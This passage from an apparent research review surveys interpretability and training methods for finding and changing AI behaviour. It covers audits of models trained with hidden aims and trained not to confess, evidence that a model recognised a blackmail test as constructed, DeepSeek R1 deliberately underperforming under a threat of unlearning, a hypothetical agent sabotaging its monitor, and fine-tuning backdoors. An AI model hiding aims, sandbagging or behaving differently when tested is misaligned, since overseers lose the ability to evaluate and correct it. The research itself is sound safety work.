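The first team seemed to succeed because of interpretability. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features it activated. One feature led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text that the teams received.

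Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search could have done the same. They used a small, unrelated model to rank the training documents by how close they were in meaning to that sentence, and an invented document came 20th. This search did not use the model under investigation, so the feature may have been mainly a convenient way to search the data. Features worked better when the search started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a conversation in which the assistant put chocolate in an unsuitable recipe. Searching for documents similar to such examples usually failed, but the researchers could still find features for reward-model bias among the active ones.

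The third team, which did not use sparse autoencoders, wrote the beginning of the model's reply to look like private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and a keyword search for these would have found the documents. The team had found them slightly earlier by searching for the name of a fictional person.

All three successful teams therefore relied on documents that stated the biases outright. The fourth team, which lacked the data, could not rule out that Anthropic had trained each odd habit directly. The game doesn't show how useful access to data is in general, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. A real model's aim might also come from many texts and rewards, none of which states it.

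### Auditing without the training data

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was also trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to a model and use one additional tool. None of the tools searched the training data. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

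The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with conversation alone. The most helpful tools worked without looking inside the model. The best one raised the success rate to 58 per cent by having another model write varied openings of ordinary text for the target model to continue.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate. An auditing tool that works well on a planted behaviour may therefore fail on the same behaviour if the developer taught it differently.

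Sometimes the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have recognised what these features pointed to, so these success rates partly measure Haiku's skill as an investigator.

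Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, provide better evidence that activations can reveal an aim. Their method uses two modules that start as copies of the model under investigation. One turns a list of activations, *h*, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, giving *ĥ*. Training reduces |*h* − *ĥ*|², and the team measured success by

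share of variation recovered = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h̄* is the average of the activations. The share reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description that leaves out something important makes the activations harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. But training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in early experiments some became gibberish, so the team began by training both modules on ordinary summaries of text.

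The researchers gave this tool to an agent investigating the model from the auditing game. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The agent could succeed without searching the training data, and the autoencoder's training text did not include the Oxford documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't help.

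The Oxford documents still contributed indirectly, because the autoencoder started as a copy of a model that had learned from them. Starting from such a copy is fair for a developer auditing its own model, but it may work less well for an aim that no training document stated. The results also depended on the layer, as descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

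Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than those that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. The agents with access to all the data looked mainly at the later stages of training, apparently because they expected the cause to be there.

Natural-language autoencoders may also help developers judge whether a test predicts behaviour in real use. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to use blackmail and didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its activations called the situation a "constructed scenario". Descriptions that suggested a test were more common in tests than in ordinary conversations, and tended to become less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. If a model behaves well because it represents a situation as a test, developers shouldn't expect the same behaviour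 in real use. However, the descriptions don't establish that this is why the model behaves well, and they often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes that recur across several tokens.

### Why do planted and natural behaviours give different results?

Natural-language autoencoders helped find a hidden aim but did not help with CHIVE's questions. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual traces. If a conversation about omelettes produces activations about reward models, an auditor can easily see that something is odd. When Gemma misreads "max" and "min", the cause is already visible in the prompt, so finding the same words in its activations adds nothing.

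The tasks also differed, which may matter as much. An auditor has to find a hypothesis, while CHIVE's predictor already has one and must judge whether it is right. Researchers could separate these two explanations by asking CHIVE's kind of question about models with planted behaviours. If the tools still didn't help, the task would be the main reason for the difference.

Natural behaviours can also leave unusual traces in a model's activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt contained the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in descriptions of activations from earlier in the prompt, before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired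 prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and then found such examples. Evidence about the mechanism led them to a likely data cause, although they don't report retraining the model without those examples.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty translations in its first three guesses every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10 attempts. Their challenge is fair, but they knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made it easier to guess.

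### Confusion or intent?

Two explanations of the same act can lead to very different predictions. Suppose that a coding agent puts a bug in the program that monitors it. If the bug was a mistake, clearer instructions or better testing might be enough to prevent another one. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably try again in some other way.

*Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a method for deciding between such explanations. The researchers developed it in six settings where AI agents do worrying things. They first read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible motives. They then change the setting in ways that should affect the behaviour under one motive but not another. Because nobody knows the true motive, they judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree on it.

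During an arithmetic test, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found a document warning that a model scoring above 50 per cent would undergo "unlearning" instead of being released. R1 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, which looks like self-preservation, but its chain of thought suggested that it was unsure whether the user wanted it to do badly. Investigators rewrote the materials to make clear that nobody wanted this, but kept the threat of unlearning. A model protecting itself should have continued to underperform, but the rate of deliberate wrong answers fell to 6.3 per cent.

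A simpler edit, which only added a sentence saying that the investigators wanted to measure R1's maximum ability, still left the rate at 34.9 per cent. That result could be mistaken for evidence of self-preservation, but in many cases R1's reasoning referred to the added sentence and then gave the document priority. When an edit has no effect, the suspected cause may be wrong, or the edit may not have changed that cause.

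Questions about what a model believes are harder to settle. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed towards actions that take less effort. The researchers found no evidence that Kimi believed it was going against the user's wishes, but confounding factors limited their confidence that it had no such belief.

A method that repeatedly finds innocent explanations might be accurate, or it might be poor at recognising harmful intent. Researchers could check by applying it to a mixture of confused models and models trained to have a harmful aim, without knowing which were which. As with the auditing tools, success on this test would not guarantee that the method could detect harmful aims that arose naturally, but failure would be a good reason to distrust its innocent explanations.

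## Which explanations help change a model's behaviour?

Knowing why a model does something doesn't always show how to make it stop. Developers can act before training by changing the data, during training by limiting what the model picks up, or afterwards by changing its activations, weights or instructions. These methods depend on different kinds of explanation, and some need hardly any.

| Change | What developers need to know | Cost and speed | How it can fail |
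|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or add pretraining text | Which kind of text teaches the behaviour | A new pretraining run | The model can still use information in its prompt |
| Fine-tune on chosen answers or rewards | What good behaviour looks like | As little as half an hour on one chip for a small model | The good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations |
| Limit a trait during fine-tuning | How to bring the trait out | Slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning | Certain prompts bring the trait back |
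| Steer activations | A direction that goes with the trait | Very cheap, and works at once | Answers become less relevant or fluent |
| Edit weights | Which weights can override the behaviour | Cheap for a single fact | The edit misses paraphrases or alters related facts |
| Write an instruction | Only what the behaviour is | Almost free, and works at once | The model ignores the instruction |

### Filtering text before pretraining

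In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, with and without text on biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 specialist documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

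On one of their two tests of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was still hard to restore after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the models had missed. The team compared this with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics. That method quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

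Filtering did not help when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the models could take the answer from the passage. Circuit breaking did help in that case, so the two methods complement each other. However, neither method, nor the two combined, worked when the models were both trained further and given such a passage.

This kind of filtering requires only a rough explanation from data. O'Brien and colleagues didn't need to know which document taught which fact, because they removed the whole group of documents, which also avoided the problem of redundant examples. Filtering probably works better for knowledge than for tendencies. A model can learn an obscure fact only from text that states or implies it, while a tendency to misbehave could come from many kinds of text. Tice and colleagues' model, for example, still misbehaved fairly often after they filtered out most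 writing about AI.

Adding text has less predictable effects. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour in Tice and colleagues' models, and synthetic repetitive text strengthened induction heads. But when O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false biology, hoping that the model would learn the wrong facts, they found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to exploit clues in the questions. Such clues were common in the original test, where always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent.

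The main drawback of changing pretraining data is the delay. A developer who finds a problem in a finished model can use this method only to prevent it in the next model.

### Can developers judge training data by reading them?

Filtering depends on recognising the harmful text. This was easy in the case of OpenAI's goblins, because a filter could search for words such as "goblin". It is harder when the same example teaches something both useful and harmful. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that filtering out such examples also discards useful training data and may leave only a small clean set.

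In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied harmful fine-tuning data that had little effect on its own but created a backdoor when they added contrasting clean data. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt has a particular feature. They found this effect in language models and in a small image classifier.

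Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model much like the two-weight toy model of emergent misalignment. The contrasting examples show the learner which feature of the prompt goes with the bad behaviour.

A training example's effect can depend on the rest of the training data, so an inspector can't certify it as safe by reading it in isolation. Training a test model on the suspect data alone wouldn't reveal a problem that depends on the other data either. Influence scores have a similar limit, because they estimate an example's effect within one training set and may not apply to another. Developers would do better to train a small model on the whole mixture and test that, although a larger model may respond differently.

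### Limiting a trait while the model learns

Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to use a model's internals to check training data and limit what the model learns from them. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that goes with a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, software can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. It compares activations from answers that show the trait with activations from answers that don't:

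*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To check a training example, researchers run it through the model and measure how far its activations lie along *v*. Suppose activations were just two numbers and *v*, scaled to length 1, were (0.6, 0.8). An example with activations (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while one with activations (4, −3) would score 0. Developers can remove the high-scoring examples or read them more closely. A high score may just reflect the conversation's subject, so it makes sense to compare it with the score of the model's own answer to the same request.

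Directions of this kind detect concepts well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) computed them in the same way for hundreds of concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. On the measure used for the CHIVE predictions, where guessing scores 0.5, the directions averaged 0.942. A language model asked to rate the passages scored 0.929, so looking inside the model added very little. But these concepts were visible in the text, and persona vectors would be most valuable for traits that aren't. If developers score each example separately, persona vectors might still miss effects that arise only when datasets are combined.

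Preventative steering uses the same vector to limit a trait during fine-tuning. Oddly, researchers add the vector for the *unwanted* trait to the activations while the model trains, and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose that the training data fit best when the activity along this direction rises by 3. If *w* is the rise that comes from changes to the weights and *s* is the amount that the researchers add, the loss might be

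(*w* + *s* − 3)²

Without steering, *s* is 0 and training raises *w* to 3. If *s* is 3, the loss is already zero, so training doesn't change *w*, and the trait disappears when the researchers remove the vector. If *s* is 2, *w* rises to 1 and the model keeps a third of the trait.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with an instruction instead of a vector. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that training does less to make it the model's default. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent when a model had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards.

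Riché and colleagues compared these methods on nine training sets that each taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one set, the assistant recommended dangerous sports in French, and the researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They also tested their own method, the inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it during fine-tuning and then discarded it.

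Averaged over the nine sets, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but weakened wanted ones more than preventative steering did. A version that learned when to apply the adapter kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted ones. The uncertainty was too large to say how much better this version was.

Every answer in one set was in French, written in a letter-shifting cipher. The model couldn't use the cipher beforehand, so no instruction could make it do so, and inoculation prompting failed. When an adapter supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French words. Across the three sets where prompts couldn't produce the unwanted trait, preventative steering worked well in two and the adapters worked well in all three.

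Inoculation prompting also left many backdoors. Prompts that shared keywords with the training instruction, or even told the model to do the opposite, could bring the trait back. The basic adapter left fewer and weaker backdoors. *Inoculation Prompting* lists several other ways to teach a model only part of what is in its data, such as adding more data or controlling which parts of the model each example can change.

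None of these methods requires a full account of how the model produces the trait. Preventative steering requires only a direction that reliably increases the trait, and an adapter requires only examples. But if adding the direction during training limits the trait, that is some evidence that training would otherwise have strengthened the trait through that direction. The persona explanation of emergent misalignment needs this kind of test.

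### Steering compared with simply asking

Researchers can also steer a trained model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. This requires no retraining, and the effect stops as soon as they stop adding the direction. The obvious alternative is to describe the desired behaviour in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues compared the two by trying to make the Gemma models work a given concept into their answers. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

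3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while one that ignores the request gets 0 however well it expresses the concept.

A direction can identify a concept accurately and still be a poor way to control it. Prompting averaged 0.894, and fine-tuning with LoRA averaged 0.615. Steering with a difference between average activations scored only 0.239, although the same directions had been the best detectors. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.165, or 0.157 when using the features that best detected each concept.

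In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. With a better way of choosing and labelling features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, but LoRA had scored well below prompting.

Newer steering methods can make a model express a concept more strongly than prompting does, but every steering method that did so in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also had worse side effects overall. The paper compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. On the smaller model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

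Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced that method in *Steer Like the LLM* and trained it to imitate what prompts do to a model's activations. They regard prompting as steering that the model carries out itself, which suggests why prompting works so well. When a model follows an instruction, its own circuits can apply the instruction where it fits, whereas simple steering pushes every token in the same direction.

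*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) provides some support for this. Steering a model only at the last token of the prompt made it begin with "Sorry" and go on to refuse the request without further steering. In general, steering briefly kept most of the control and damaged the model's abilities less than steering for longer.

These comparisons used fairly small models, and the main ones tested concepts that are easy to name in a prompt. Their results may not apply to a trait that nobody can describe well, or to a model that doesn't follow its instructions. Steering's strength can also be adjusted, which Yang and colleagues consider its main remaining advantage. But for an ordinary habit such as mentioning goblins, it makes sense to try an instruction first, as OpenAI did in Codex, because an instruction doesn't require an explanation of the habit.

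### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Weight editing changes a few of a model's weights directly and permanently. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*, and that *k* is the input when the model reads "Paris". If we want the layer to produce *r* for this input instead of *Wk*, we can use

*W*(new) = *W* + (*r* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *r*. An input at right angles to *k* produces the same output as before, so an ideal edit would change only the model's output about Paris. Real inputs overlap with *k*, and ROME, an editing method from 2022, uses statistics about other subjects to limit unintended changes.

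It seems natural to change a fact in a model by finding where the model stores it and editing it there. Researchers chose which layers ROME edits partly by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They add random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring the answer back when restored carry the information. For a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

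In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps in editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used the editing method ROME to replace each with a falsehood at various layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

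Part of the reason may be that nearly every edit worked. ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little left for tracing to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and the tracing results still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

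An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Suppose a model's preference for "France" over "Sweden" is the sum of its layers' contributions, with 4 from layer 15 and 1 from the rest. Tracing would correctly identify layer 15 as the main source. Removing that contribution leaves a preference of 1, so the model still answers "France". An edit that subtracts 8 at layer 6 instead brings the total to −3, and the model answers "Sweden". Tracing explains what produces the current output, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change would be most effective.

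The same mismatch makes a successful edit weak evidence about where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, 16 of which earlier methods would identify as where it represents truthfulness. Simple steering at these 16 heads made the model more truthful than steering at random ones did. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these was about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, yet none of the five stood out when probed for truthfulness.

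Knowing *what* a component represents can still help control a model. Anthropic's researchers could make Claude answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" because they had found features for California. The editing results are mainly evidence against the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model normally produces it.

### Do developers need to understand what training builds?

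Developers still rely mostly on data to make models behave well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most current alignment methods change a model's internal structure only indirectly. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter what training favours, and training then produces a structure that fits. Because the data don't determine which structure forms, the researchers think developers need to understand how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour. The eventual aim would be to choose data for the structure they produce, as Wang and Murfet did with their bracket sequences.

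Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error may be enough, since developers built today's models without this understanding. Engineers first built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe as temperatures and pressures rose. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory before giving AI systems much more power. It doesn't show that the theory must describe a model's internal structure in detail, because thermodynamics predicts an engine's behaviour without following every molecule.

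Recent results suggest that trial and error can do much to fix a problem that is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods and data that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems studied, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark not used in the search and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Anthropic's training against blackmail also worked without explaining the circuits involved.

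But each of the ten problems already had public benchmarks, and developers can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument is most convincing here, because knowing what structure the training had produced might show in advance where the good behaviour would stop.

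A different reply is that this understanding is unattainable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but point out that researchers have already found interpretable structure using sparse autoencoders. Since then, two leading teams have adopted more modest aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular problems and measuring whether its methods help. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' written reasoning.

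A partial explanation can be enough to help change a model's behaviour. For example, investigators needed a good clue to find the faulty translations behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, but they didn't need to understand the whole circuit.
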